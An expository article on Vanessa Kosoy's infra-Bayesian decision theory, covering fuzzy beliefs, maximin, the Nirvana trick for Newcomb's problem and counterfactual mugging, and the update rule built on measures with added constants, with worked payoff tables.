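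*Linear infra-Bayesian bandits* reports a similar pattern in a more general setting. Learning works better when the sets of distributions are affine, meaning closed under weighted averages even when some weights are negative. Linear equations are enough to describe such sets, while convex sets in general also need inequalities. For example, if the probability that a bit is 1 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.45, the set is convex but not affine. The regret bounds also depend on quantities that have no counterpart in classical learning theory.

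### Fuzzy beliefs

With a convex set, an environment either counts fully toward the worst case or does not count at all. In late 2019, Kosoy generalised this to degrees of membership. A fuzzy belief is a concave function φ that gives each environment a number between 0 and 1, with 1 as the least upper bound. Concave means that a mixture's degree of membership is at least the weighted average of the degrees of its parts. Under a fuzzy belief φ, the value of a policy π is

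V_π(φ, γ) = 1 + inf over μ of ( E_μπ[U(γ)] − φ(μ) ).

An environment with degree 1 contributes the policy's expected utility in that environment. A lower degree adds 1 − φ(μ) to that expected utility, which makes the environment less useful to Murphy. An environment with degree 0 contributes at least 1, so it never lowers the value.

An ordinary incomplete model is the special case where φ is the smallest concave function that equals 1 throughout the set. The value of a policy is then its worst-case expected utility in the set. Environments outside the set can have degrees above 0, but they do not change this value. For example, suppose an environment with degree p is a mixture that puts weight p on a member of the set and the rest on an environment outside the set. The mixture contributes at least 1 − p plus p times the member's expected utility, which is never less than the member contributes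 alone.

The degrees matter when an agent should expect more in some environments than in others. Suppose there are two environments, μ₁ and μ₂, and the agent can follow either a safe policy or a bold one.

| Policy | Expected utility in μ₁ | Expected utility in μ₂ | Value if both degrees are 1 | Value if the degrees are 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bold | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

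With both degrees at 1, the agent applies ordinary maximin and chooses the safe policy, which does 0.1 better than the bold policy in μ₁ but 0.5 worse in μ₂. With degrees of 0.5 and 1, it chooses the bold policy.

Kosoy also needed a way to combine fuzzy beliefs, since a quasi-Bayesian agent has a prior over many of them. Suppose it gives hypothesis φᵢ the weight ζᵢ. The combined belief φ_ζ considers every way of writing μ as a mixture of environments μᵢ, one for each hypothesis, with the weights ζᵢ. It takes the highest average degree that any of these allows:

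φ_ζ(μ) = sup of Σ ζᵢ φᵢ(μᵢ), over all μᵢ with Σ ζᵢ μᵢ = μ.

Under this definition, Murphy in effect chooses a separate environment for each hypothesis. Expected utility in a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities in its parts, so the worst case also splits into separate parts, and

V_π(φ_ζ, γ) = Σ ζᵢ V_π(φᵢ, γ).

The policy with the highest value under the combined belief therefore has the lowest Bayesian regret, and it learns the prior if any policy does. Bayesian reinforcement learning has the same result for ordinary environments, and both versions depend on being able to mix environments without changing any policy's expected value. Kosoy also gave a rule for updating fuzzy beliefs, after admitting that she had been confused about it in an earlier comment.

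### How much maximin can express

Fuzzy beliefs gave Kosoy another argument for maximin. One can think of φ(μ) as the amount of utility that a policy ought to achieve in μ. The value of the policy is then 1 minus its largest shortfall, and it equals 1 if the policy meets the demand everywhere. So if some policy can meet a set of demands of the form

lim as γ → 1 of E_μπ[U(γ)] ≥ f(μ), for every environment μ,

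then an agent that learns the corresponding fuzzy belief will meet them too. The function f does not have to be concave. A policy's expected utility in a mixture is a weighted average, so a policy that achieves f everywhere also achieves the smallest concave function above f.

Many standard goals have this form. For example, one may want a policy to do at least as well as some fixed reference policy in every environment. In that case, f(μ) is the reference policy's expected utility in μ.

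Maximin over the fuzzy belief with degrees 0.5 and 1 makes the same choice as minimax regret, which is usually presented as its rival. Minimax regret compares a policy with the best possible policy for each environment and minimises the largest gap. In the table, the best possible utilities are 0.4 in μ₁ and 0.9 in μ₂, so the safe policy's largest regret is 0.5 and the bold policy's is 0.1. The degrees are these best possible utilities plus 0.1. Adding 0.1 brings the highest degree to 1 and lowers the value of both policies by 0.1, so it does not affect the choice. In general, the best possible utility depends on γ, so the fuzzy belief has to depend on γ too, which Kosoy did not consider a problem for the basic theory.

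She extended the argument to demands that depend on the policy itself. This requires a predictor that guesses the policy, and a reward for wrong guesses large enough that worst-case planning treats the guesses as right. One can then demand that no change of a particular kind would improve the policy. One can also limit a policy's computation by demanding a utility of 1 from every policy that exceeds the limit.

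This answers the objection that minimax regret is a better rule than maximin, since the agent can follow either. But it doesn't settle which demands an agent should try to meet. The choice between the safe and the bold policy now depends on the fuzzy belief φ instead of the decision rule, so people who disagreed about the rule may still disagree about φ.

Kosoy acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing that the framework's generality could count as a drawback because a more general framework contains less information and imposes fewer useful constraints. She still considered it the correct starting point because it provides a language for stating what an agent should achieve. The constraints would have to come from theorems about which classes of fuzzy beliefs agents can learn and how much data and computation this learning requires. She also guessed that an ideal rational agent would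 have a prior over fuzzy beliefs that is universal in some suitable sense, which she did not specify.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, whose first author is Appel, gave a general theory of regret for such agents years later. The paper extends a theory by Foster and colleagues that comes close to giving tight bounds for all reasonable classes of ordinary hypotheses in bandits and reinforcement learning. The bounds for incomplete hypotheses are not quite as tight. The algorithm that achieves them forms its beliefs in a way that resembles logical induction and then acts on those beliefs.

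## Predictors modelled as an opponent's guess

Kosoy did not design incomplete models with Omega in mind. MIRI had announced the forecasting paper as work on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. The observer in that paper makes no decisions, so Omega would have none to predict. In late 2019, Kosoy wrote in a short forum post that she had recently realised that incomplete models offer a natural way to solve every decision problem involving Omega, once an agent acts on them by maximin.

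A quasi-Bayesian agent plans against Murphy, who picks the worst environment in a set. Kosoy proposed that Murphy also take over Omega's role as predictor. Wherever the rules of a problem have Omega predict what the agent would do in some situation, Murphy guesses instead, and the agent cannot see the guess directly. If the situation arises and the agent's action matches the guess, the problem continues under its original rules, but if the action contradicts the guess, the agent receives an infinite reward or a large enough finite one. Each way Murphy might choose the guesses gives one environment, and together these environments form an incomplete model.

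In Newcomb's problem, rewarding the agent for a false guess changes which choice maximin recommends. If Murphy makes the guess and the payoffs are the usual ones, an agent that takes only the first box gets nothing when Murphy guesses that it will take both, while an agent that takes both always gets at least $1,000. Maximin therefore recommends taking both. If a false guess instead pays the agent $2,000,000, Murphy always minimizes the agent's payoff by guessing correctly. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box, as if its action controlled the guess.

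Kosoy called the outcome with infinite reward Nirvana, and the construction became known as the Nirvana trick.

### Counterfactual mugging as a game

Kosoy worked through the details for counterfactual mugging. In her version the agent plays repeatedly, the prize is 1 and the payment is 0.1. Each round has four steps:

1. Murphy guesses whether the agent will pay if Omega asks.
2. A fair coin determines whether Omega asks.
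3. If Omega does not ask, the agent receives 1 if Murphy guessed that it would pay, and nothing otherwise. The guess remains untested.
4. If Omega asks, the agent either pays 0.1 or refuses. If its action makes Murphy's guess false, it also receives a bonus of 2.

The agent observes only its reward and whether Omega asks for payment, so it has to decide without knowing the guess. Its expected reward per round is as follows.

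| Policy | Murphy guesses "pays" | Murphy guesses "refuses" | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.45 | ½ × 0 + ½ × (2 − 0.1) = 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Refuse | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Murphy could also guess at random, but this would average the two figures in a row and could not go below the lower one. The maximin policy is therefore to pay, and the worst case for each policy is the one in which Murphy guesses correctly.

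The agent would pay for any bonus above 0.1, the amount of the payment. With a bonus of b, paying yields 0.45 after a true guess and ½(b − 0.1) after a false one, so it guarantees the smaller of these. Refusing guarantees 0, so paying is better whenever b is above 0.1. With no bonus, paying could lose 0.05 a round on average, and the agent would refuse.

A small bonus can lead the agent to the right choice while making the guaranteed value too low. If b is 0.5, for example, paying guarantees only 0.2, because Murphy does better by guessing falsely and withholding the prize. The guarantee reaches 0.45 when b is at least 1. In the dollar version of the problem, any bonus above $100 makes the agent pay, and a bonus of at least $1,000,000 raises the guarantee to $499,950, the expected value under UDT.

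The bonus must be larger the less often Omega asks. If Murphy falsely guesses that the agent will refuse, the agent loses the prize in the rounds when Omega doesn't ask, but gets the bonus in the rounds when Omega does. If Omega asks with probability q, the two effects balance when b = (1 − q)/q. This is 1 for a fair coin and 99 if Omega asks once in a hundred rounds. An infinite bonus is large enough whenever q is above zero.

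If q is zero, no action ever tests the guess, and no reward is large enough. This limit later showed up in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In her post, Kosoy had referred to all problems involving Omega, but in her AXRP interview she said that infra-Bayesianism solves the problems for which UDT was invented, "or at least a very large class of those problems".

Kosoy thought the construction would also cover logical counterfactual mugging, in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. For example, Omega might ask for payment if some distant digit of π is even. An agent that cannot compute the digit cannot tell it apart from a coin flip, so it can use the same hypothesis and will pay.

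The best choice is less obvious if the agent can run a program that computes the digit. Kosoy was also working on a model called Turing reinforcement learning, in which a simple core agent can use a computer. She wrote that the best policy there would still be to pay, because the core agent would treat the program's output as another result of the same coin flip and choose its policy as if it had not seen that output. When a commenter asked about a related problem, in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, she answered that such agents could learn whether it is better to predict or to be predictable. She did not prove either claim in the discussion.

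### Counterfactuals inside the hypothesis

Earlier attempts to make UDT precise had the agent look for copies of itself in an objective description of the universe. The underlying difficulty, according to *Embedded Agency*, is that an agent that is part of its environment must optimise something that is not a function. If it were a function, the agent could put in each possible action and compare the results. But a complete description of a world that contains the agent already includes what the agent does, and doesn't specify what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

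One commenter brought up Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who predicts perfectly rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. A traveller who would never pay never reaches town, so it is unclear what the driver is predicting about that traveller. The commenter proposed treating the traveller as a procedure that takes inputs, and asking what it would output if given the inconsistent information that it was in town. Kosoy replied that this was the crux of the whole problem.

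In Kosoy's construction, the agent never needs an objective description. Each environment in its hypothesis is a function that specifies what follows every action the agent might take, including the actions that would prove Murphy wrong. Another commenter suggested that instead of assuming the predictor is always right, one can assume a reward whenever it is wrong and apply maximin. Kosoy agreed that this was about right, and added that her game is completely defined, unlike the assumption it replaces.

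Kosoy also concluded that counterfactuals have no meaning independent of an observer. Suppose Omega has predicted that the agent will take both boxes, and consider what would happen if the agent took only one. From the agent's point of view, it would reach Nirvana. From Omega's, the agent would find an empty box and learn that its beliefs were wrong. From a third person's, the question is ill-defined because that choice has probability zero. Kosoy thought one should look for consistency conditions between these points of view instead of a single correct answer.

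In Newcomb's problem, the trick gives the same result as evidential decision theory with zero probability assigned to Omega making an error. The two differ when the agent observes something before acting. In counterfactual mugging, the evidential agent refuses to pay, but Kosoy's agent pays because it compares whole policies from the point of view it had before the coin flip.

Kosoy also mentioned XOR blackmail on AXRP, a problem in which causal decision theory succeeds and evidential decision theory fails. In the usual version, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner would pay if sent a letter demanding $1,000. The blackmailer sends the letter if either the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both.

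An owner who follows evidential decision theory pays, because among people who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites. But paying does not remove termites. An owner disposed to pay loses an average of $10,000 to termites and another $990 to the blackmailer, while an owner disposed to refuse loses only the $10,000. These average losses are also the worst-case values if Murphy guesses in the blackmailer's place, so Kosoy's agent refuses, by the same rule that makes it pay Omega.

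### The objection that this is a different problem

A commenter objected that Newcomb's problem already includes payoffs for when Omega is wrong. An agent that takes one box after Omega has predicted two gets nothing. The commenter suggested that changing that payoff to infinity might formalise the wrong problem.

Kosoy replied that one should judge the agent by what it does. In a repeated Newcomb-like problem, a quasi-Bayesian agent will learn to get the reward that a UDT agent would get, and an outside observer will have to admit that it behaves rationally, however it models the world internally.

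This works because the agent never receives the altered payoff. A real Omega responds to the agent's policy, so no single environment describes it for every policy. But for any particular deterministic policy, a perfect Omega acts exactly like a Murphy whose guesses about that policy are all true, and the hypothesis contains an environment with those guesses. The agent therefore actually earns at least its worst-case value. Since none of the guesses are false, nothing the agent observes contradicts its belief that a false guess would have earned a bonus.

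The reply therefore depends on Kosoy's learning guarantee, which requires that the agent play many rounds, that its prior be learnable, and that the prior contain a hypothesis in which false guesses bring the bonus. In a single round of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot learn that Omega predicts it, so the defence based on long-run earnings does not apply. The post gave a general recipe and one worked game, but no theorem covering all such problems.

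The commenter was willing to accept the reply and offered another way to read the trick. The original payoffs stay the same, but a third person, perhaps the mad scientist who built Omega, offers the agent a billion dollars if it proves Omega wrong. This offer leads a maximin agent to choose one box, and it costs the scientist nothing if Omega never errs. The commenter was still unsure why maximin was the right rule and what would happen if the agent could randomize. Kosoy defended maximin on the basis of its guarantees.

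### Predictors that make mistakes

Another commenter argued that one can freely choose the payoff for an error by Omega only if the error is impossible. If Omega is sometimes wrong, the agent can observe what happens in those cases, so its hypothesis has to include the correct payoff.

Kosoy handled an imperfect predictor by splitting it into a perfect predictor and random noise. Murphy still makes a guess, and Nirvana still depends on whether that guess is correct, but Omega acts on a noisy copy of the guess. The agent therefore has correct beliefs about what it gets when Omega errs, and expects Nirvana only if the perfect predictor is wrong.

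Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the noise reverses the guess 10% of the time. If the guess was correct before the noise, taking one box yields $1,000,000 with 90% probability, an average of $900,000. Taking both yields a certain $1,000 plus a 10% chance of the million, an average of $101,000. With a large enough bonus, these are the worst cases, so the agent takes one box. It will find the box empty in a tenth of the rounds, as its hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis without noise rules out an empty box with no bonus, so a single one would have refuted it.

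The same method shows how unreliable Omega can be before the agent stops paying in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the original guess is correct, but noise reverses it with probability e. Paying then yields ½(1 − e) − 0.05, and refusing yields ½e. At e = 0.1 these are 0.40 and 0.05. The agent pays as long as e is below 0.45. This seems reasonable, since an Omega that is wrong almost half the time hardly rewards a willingness to pay.

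This simple version assumes that Omega's errors are independent of everything the agent does. If Omega misjudged the agent only in certain situations or after certain histories, the hypothesis would have to model the noise in more detail.

### Why the policies have to be deterministic

All these calculations assume that the agent cannot randomize in a way that Murphy fails to foresee. If it could flip a private coin, any guess about its action would have some chance of being false, and even a tiny chance of the infinite reward for a false guess would make the expected reward infinite. Paying on one request in a thousand would then guarantee the same infinite expected reward as paying on half of them. All such policies would rank equally under maximin, and above always paying.

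A finite bonus doesn't remove the problem in general. In Kosoy's game with a bonus of 2, an agent that pays with probability p expects 1.5 − 1.05p if Murphy guesses "pays" and 0.95p if Murphy guesses "refuses". Its guarantee, the lower of the two, is highest at p = ¾, where both are about 0.71. The agent would therefore refuse a quarter of the time in the hope of bonuses for fooling Murphy. But if the real Omega can also predict the agent's random choice, the agent never gets a bonus and earns only ¾ × 0.45, or about 0.34 a round. A bonus of 1 would work in this game, because the guarantee is then 0.45p and the agent does best by always paying, but the right bonus would differ from problem to problem.

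Kosoy therefore used a deterministic version of the theory, in which a policy specifies one action for every history and the agent learns to achieve the maximin value among such policies. This version still covers randomized policies, which Kosoy regarded as a special case of deterministic ones. If the agent flips a coin that Omega can foresee, the result is one more observation, and Murphy can guess what the agent will do after heads and after tails. If nothing else in the world can see the coin, the hypothesis can include a random number generator hidden from the rest of the environment.

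With a hidden coin, however, Omega can predict only the probabilities of the agent's actions. A single action can't show whether a prediction of 70% was right, so the hypothesis needs a statistical test of Omega's record. Kosoy proposed a family of hypotheses, each with its own threshold for calling the predictions wrong. An accurate Omega should stay below all but finitely many of the thresholds, and a persistently inaccurate one should eventually exceed every threshold. If Omega is accurate, at least one hypothesis in the family would then be true, and the agent could learn it.

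Her test, which she added to a comment after first leaving the details open, measures how much money a gambler could make by betting against Omega. In Newcomb's problem, the gambler always bets that the agent will take one box. If Omega gives this a probability of p, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars when the agent takes one box and loses $1 when the agent doesn't. The bet is fair if p is correct. But if Omega keeps giving one-boxing a probability of 80% and the agent always takes one box, the gambler makes 25 cents a round and reaches $100 after 400 rounds.

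Under the hypothesis with a threshold of $100, Murphy must keep the gambler's winnings below that amount, so the predictions for an agent that always takes one box must quickly approach certainty. If Omega fills the first box with probability p, this agent will find it empty fewer than 100 times on average over the entire game. As the agent becomes more patient, this loss becomes negligible, and the agent's average reward approaches $1,000,000 a round.

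The test as Kosoy stated it can reject an accurate Omega. If the agent takes one box at random half the time and Omega correctly says 50%, the gambler wins or loses $1 with equal probability each round. The gambler's running total eventually passes every threshold, so Omega fails the test. Starting the gambler with $1 and letting it stake only half its money each round fixes this. Against an accurate Omega, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches n dollars is then at most 1/n. If the agent always takes one box and Omega keeps underestimating the chance of that, the gambler's money still grows without limit.

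For other problems, Kosoy suggested that the gambler should bet on the agent following the policy recommended by functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. The hypothesis then has to include that policy from the start. In the simpler game with a yes-or-no guess, the hypothesis contains only the rules of the problem and the bonus, and the agent uses maximin to work out that it should pay.

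## Why updating required measures with an added constant

In the games with Omega, the agent chooses a complete policy before play begins. But an agent in a large world cannot plan a response to everything it might see. It has to decide what to do as it goes along, so it needs a rule for updating its beliefs.

The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and then apply maximin to the results. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows this rule abandons its own plan. With a prize of 1, a payment of 0.1 and a bonus of 2 for a false guess, the best policy in advance is to pay, which guarantees 0.45 a round. Once Omega asks for the payment, paying yields −0.1 if Murphy guessed "pays" and 1.9 if Murphy guessed "refuses", so it guarantees −0.1. Refusing yields 2 or 0 for the same two guesses, so it guarantees 0, and the agent refuses.

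Kosoy told AXRP that counterfactual mugging is the perfect example of what goes wrong. A maximin policy often hedges by giving up something in one branch so that the agent doesn't do too badly overall. An agent that updates each distribution separately forgets the branches it did not enter, so it has no reason to keep hedging.

A Bayesian with a single distribution over environments does not have this problem as long as the environments respond only to its actions. A policy's expected utility is then a sum with one term for each branch, and the agent can maximise each term separately. Under maximin, Murphy picks one member of the set, and that member determines the terms for all the branches. The best action in one branch can therefore depend on the utility the agent would have received in another.

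### The obstacle behind the 2020 work

Appel's short summary of Kosoy's posts turned into a joint project, and the obstacle they describe was updating. Kosoy's 2019 space of environments came with a way to update a single environment, but they could find no good rule for updating a set of environments.

The first requirement for a new theory was a sensible update with dynamic consistency. Suppose two policies differ only in what they do after some history h. If the agent prefers the first policy's continuation once it has observed h, dynamic consistency requires that the first policy was also better from the start.

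The more general object that Kosoy found met this requirement and included her earlier ones as special cases. The sequence opened with an introduction and two long technical posts, and the authors said it superseded everything they had written about incomplete models. They warned readers that nobody could absorb it in one sitting, and organised a group reading on a chat server. They have since marked its notation as obsolete and now refer newcomers to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb.

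### A coin and two environments

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the obstacle with a game that has no predictor. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in, COPY or REVERSE HEADS. COPY gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS gives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent answers, but if the coin lands heads, it gives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

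The table gives each policy's expected payoff before the flip. In each sum, the first number comes from the tails branch and the second from the heads branch.

| Answer on tails | Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
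| "heads" | "tails" | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so Bayes' rule eliminates neither. Saying "heads" gives 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer guarantees only 0, so an agent that updates the environments separately is indifferent between them. If it says "heads", it is following a policy that guaranteed only 0.25 before the flip.

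A commenter changed one payoff and turned the tie into a preference reversal. In this version, REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 for saying "heads" on heads. In advance, always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees 0.3. But after heads, separate updating assigns 0.1 to "heads" and 0 to "tails", so the agent strictly prefers to say "heads", contrary to its original plan.

Randomizing does not help either. If the agent in the original game has a private coin that Murphy cannot foresee, its best plan is to say "tails" on tails, and on heads to say "tails" three quarters of the time, which guarantees 0.625. But under the separate update, the best choice after heads is to say each answer half the time, and that policy guaranteed only 0.5 in advance.

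Separate updating throws away the first number in each sum of the table. This number is the agent's off-history value, the expected utility it collects in branches that its observations have ruled out. An agent that says "tails" on tails has an off-history value of 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it adds these back after seeing heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, as in the first two rows, so it says "tails" as planned.

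The right answer on heads depends on what the agent would have said on tails. Suppose it had made the mistake of committing to "heads" on tails. Its off-history values are then 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When these are added, "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0 (the last two rows), so this agent should say "heads".

The same correction works in counterfactual mugging. If Omega does not ask, the agent wins the prize only if Murphy guessed "pays", so the off-history value is 0.5 after that guess and 0 after the other. Paying then guarantees 0.45, the smaller of 0.5 − 0.05 and 0 + 0.95. Refusing guarantees 0, the smaller of 0.5 + 1 and 0, so the agent pays even though it knows it lost the coin toss.

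### Kosoy's first rule for fuzzy beliefs

Kosoy had already proposed an update in late 2019, for the fuzzy beliefs that give each environment a degree of membership. She began by admitting that she had been somewhat confused about the right rule in an earlier comment, and added that she thought she had now figured it out. Her rule first selects a reference environment,

μ* = argmax over μ of min over π of ( φ(μ) − E_μπ[U] ),

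which is the environment Murphy would choose if the agent could reply with its best policy. Let ν be a possible environment from h onward. To find its updated degree, one builds an environment that behaves like ν after h and like μ* everywhere else, and looks up the degree of this composite under φ. Adding a constant then brings the highest degree back to 1.

The rule did account for the other branches, but it filled them with the same environment for every ν. In the coin game, this loses the information the agent needs. The reference environment is an equal mixture of COPY and REVERSE HEADS, where the best policy earns only 0.625. If the coin lands heads in this mixture, each answer wins half the time.

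Murphy gains nothing by changing what happens after heads to counter a particular answer, because the changed branch no longer fits the fixed tails branch, and the composite's degree falls by at least as much as the agent's payoff. For example, joining COPY's heads branch to the mixture's tails branch gives a composite with a degree of only 0.5. Murphy therefore keeps to the mixture, so "heads" and "tails" have the same value under the updated belief, although in advance they were worth 0.25 and 0.5. To recover that difference, the agent needs a separate off-history value for each environment.

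### A weight and a constant

In the coin game, both environments gave the observation the same probability. When the probabilities differ, updating each environment separately and putting the results back in a set also loses the information about which one predicted the observation better, as adamShimi (2021) points out in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*. A Bayesian would use this information to shift toward a hypothesis that predicted the observation and away from one that nearly ruled it out.

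Suppose distribution μ₁ gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and μ₂ gave it 0.01. The agent can keep this information by skipping the last step of Bayes' rule, which is to divide by the probability of the observation. It deletes every outcome that the observation rules out and keeps the rest at their original probabilities. Each distribution becomes a measure, which assigns amounts to outcomes as a distribution does but need not sum to 1. The measures from μ₁ and μ₂ sum to 0.5 and 0.01 respectively.

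These weights alone are not enough, and can even make maximin behave strangely. Suppose the agent would have earned 0.6 on average under either distribution if it had observed anything else. It now chooses between two actions. Action A has an expected utility of 0.9 under μ₁ and 0.1 under μ₂, while action B has 0.2 under μ₁ and 0.8 under μ₂.

| What the agent keeps | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
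|---|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor off-history values | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.2, 0.8) = 0.2 | B |
| Weights only | min(0.45, 0.001) = 0.001 | min(0.1, 0.008) = 0.008 | B |
| Weights and off-history values | min(0.3 + 0.45, 0.594 + 0.001) = 0.595 | min(0.3 + 0.1, 0.594 + 0.008) = 0.4 | A |

The last row matches the plan the agent would have made before the observation. In the middle row, μ₂ has so little weight left that every action looks nearly worthless under it, so Murphy picks μ₂ even though the observation is evidence against it. Under μ₂, the agent would almost certainly have seen something else and earned 0.6. Adding this value back removes the distortion.

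So each member of the set needs a measure and a number. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy call the pair (m, b) an a-measure, where m is a measure with no negative parts and b is a constant of at least 0. The measure m can also be written as λμ, a probability distribution μ multiplied by a weight λ. The "a" stands for affine, which means linear plus a constant. Kosoy gave λ and b the same roles in her interview, where she said that the multiplier tracks the prior probability of reaching the current branch and the constant tracks expected utility in the counterfactual branches.

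Let f be a function that assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and write m(f) for the sum or integral of f weighted by m. The expectation of f under a set B of such pairs is

E_B(f) = inf over (m, b) in B of ( m(f) + b ).

This is the maximin value again, with weights and constants included. An ordinary convex set of distributions is the case where every weight is 1 and every constant is 0.

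Fuzzy beliefs already contained the constant. Under a fuzzy belief φ, Murphy picks the environment μ with the lowest E_μπ[U] + (1 − φ(μ)), so each environment behaves like an a-measure with weight 1 and constant 1 − φ(μ). An environment is a poor choice for Murphy if its degree is low, or if the agent would have done well in it after a different observation. But fuzzy beliefs gave every environment a weight of 1, so they could not represent that one environment had made the observation fifty times as likely as another.

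### Measures with negative parts

The 2020 theory goes one step further and lets the measure take negative values. Let m⁻ be the negative part of m. An sa-measure, short for signed affine measure, is a pair (m, b) with

b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0,

which means that the constant is at least as large as the total negative amount. For example, suppose there are two possible outcomes, and m assigns 0.5 to one and −0.2 to the other. With a constant of 0.2 this is an sa-measure, but with a constant of 0.1 it is not. The condition ensures that m(f) + b can never fall below 0. The worst utility function for this pair gives 0 to the first outcome and 1 to the second, and the result is then −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

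If there is only one possible outcome, m and b are two numbers, so each pair is a point in a plane. The a-measures fill the quarter where neither number is negative. The sa-measures also include the wedge next to it where m is negative and b is at least −m. With n outcomes, the points lie in a space of n + 1 dimensions. adamShimi recommends this finite case for understanding the definitions without functional analysis.

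Kosoy and Appel added the negative parts, which updating does not need, to make it easier to tell when two sets express the same belief. They compared these parts to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps of a calculation but not in its results.

### The update rule

Suppose the agent has a set H of these pairs and then observes that the true outcome lies in a set Z. Let g be a function that gives the utility of each outcome outside Z. The raw update cuts m down to the part inside Z, written m_Z, and moves the utility collected outside into the constant:

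(m, b) → ( m_Z , b + m_outside(g) ).

The result still needs a counterpart to the rule that probabilities sum to 1. Kosoy and Appel required that an infradistribution give an expectation of 0 to the function that is 0 everywhere and 1 to the function that is 1 everywhere. The agent restores this property by subtracting one number from every constant and dividing everything by another. To find them, it compares the worst and best that could happen inside Z while the utility outside stays at g:

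low = E_H( 0 inside Z, g outside )

high = E_H( 1 inside Z, g outside )

P = high − low.

The full update is then

(m, b) → ( m_Z / P , ( b + m_outside(g) − low ) / P ),

after which one may have to add limit points and redundant members that don't affect any expectation.

In the coin game, an agent that says "tails" on tails can expect at least min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25 if it earns nothing on heads, and at least min(0.5 + 0.5, 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.75 if it earns 1 on heads. P is the difference, 0.5. After heads, COPY and REVERSE HEADS both have a weight of 1, with constants of 0.5 and 0 respectively. Saying "heads" is now worth min(1 + 0.5, 0 + 0) = 0, and saying "tails" is worth min(0 + 0.5, 1 + 0) = 0.5.

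The rule is dynamically consistent because it does nothing except rescale the original values. Let f be the utility that some continuation yields inside Z. Then

E_H( f inside Z, g outside ) = low + P × E_updated( f ).

The left side is the value of the whole plan before the observation. Neither low nor P depends on f, so as long as P is above 0, the continuation with the highest value after the update also gives the whole plan its highest value, given what the agent does elsewhere. In the coin game, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 for "heads", which match the guarantees in the table.

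If H contains a single probability distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. What the agent earns outside Z then adds equally to low and high, so P is the probability of Z, and subtracting low brings the constant back to 0. A Bayesian therefore never has to track off-history value. If H has several members, the rule subtracts the same number from each, so the differences between their off-history values remain.

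The same formula covers uncertain evidence if Z is replaced with a continuous function L that gives the probability of the observation for each outcome. The update then multiplies the measure by L and weights g by 1 − L.

### How much is at stake

Kosoy and Appel interpreted P as the amount the agent has at stake in Z, or how much its guarantee could rise if things went perfectly there instead of as badly as possible. For the set containing μ₁ and μ₂, low is min(0.3, 0.594) = 0.3 and high is min(0.8, 0.604) = 0.604, so P is 0.304. This lies between the two probabilities of the observation, 0.5 and 0.01, but P is not a probability in general because it depends on what the agent would have earned elsewhere.

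This interpretation matters when the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, each of which is a set. Suppose hypothesis Hᵢ has prior weight ζᵢ, and its own value of P is Pᵢ. After the observation, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and gives it the new weight

ζᵢPᵢ / Σ ζⱼPⱼ.

If every hypothesis is an ordinary distribution, this is Bayes' theorem. If one hypothesis is the set of μ₁ and μ₂ and the other is an ordinary distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.152, equal prior weights become two thirds and one third. If g stays the same, updating on one event and then another leads to the same belief as updating on both at once.

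The update fails when P is 0, just as Bayes' rule fails for an event of probability zero. But P can be 0 even if some members of the set made the observation likely. Suppose the set contains a third distribution, μ₀, alongside μ₁ and μ₂, and that μ₀ ruled out the observation and gave the agent an expected payoff of only 0.2. A Bayesian would discard μ₀. The infra-Bayesian update keeps it as the zero measure with a constant of 0.2. Since the agent would have earned at least 0.3 elsewhere under each of the other two, μ₀ is the worst case whatever the agent does now. Low and high are therefore both 0.2, so P is 0.

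The agent then has no preference between A and B, although the only distribution that makes it indifferent is one it knows to be false. Dynamic consistency requires this result, because both plans guaranteed 0.2 before the observation and a maximin agent was therefore already indifferent between them. The prior limits this problem by giving a hypothesis with P = 0 a weight of 0. If the choice still matters under another hypothesis in the prior, the agent acts on that hypothesis.

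### A belief that includes what the agent wants

Bayesians usually keep beliefs and goals separate. Two people with the same prior and the same evidence have the same posterior, even if one hopes for rain and the other for sun. The infra-Bayesian update mixes the two, because g depends on the agent's utility function and the measures outside Z depend on what the agent would have done there.

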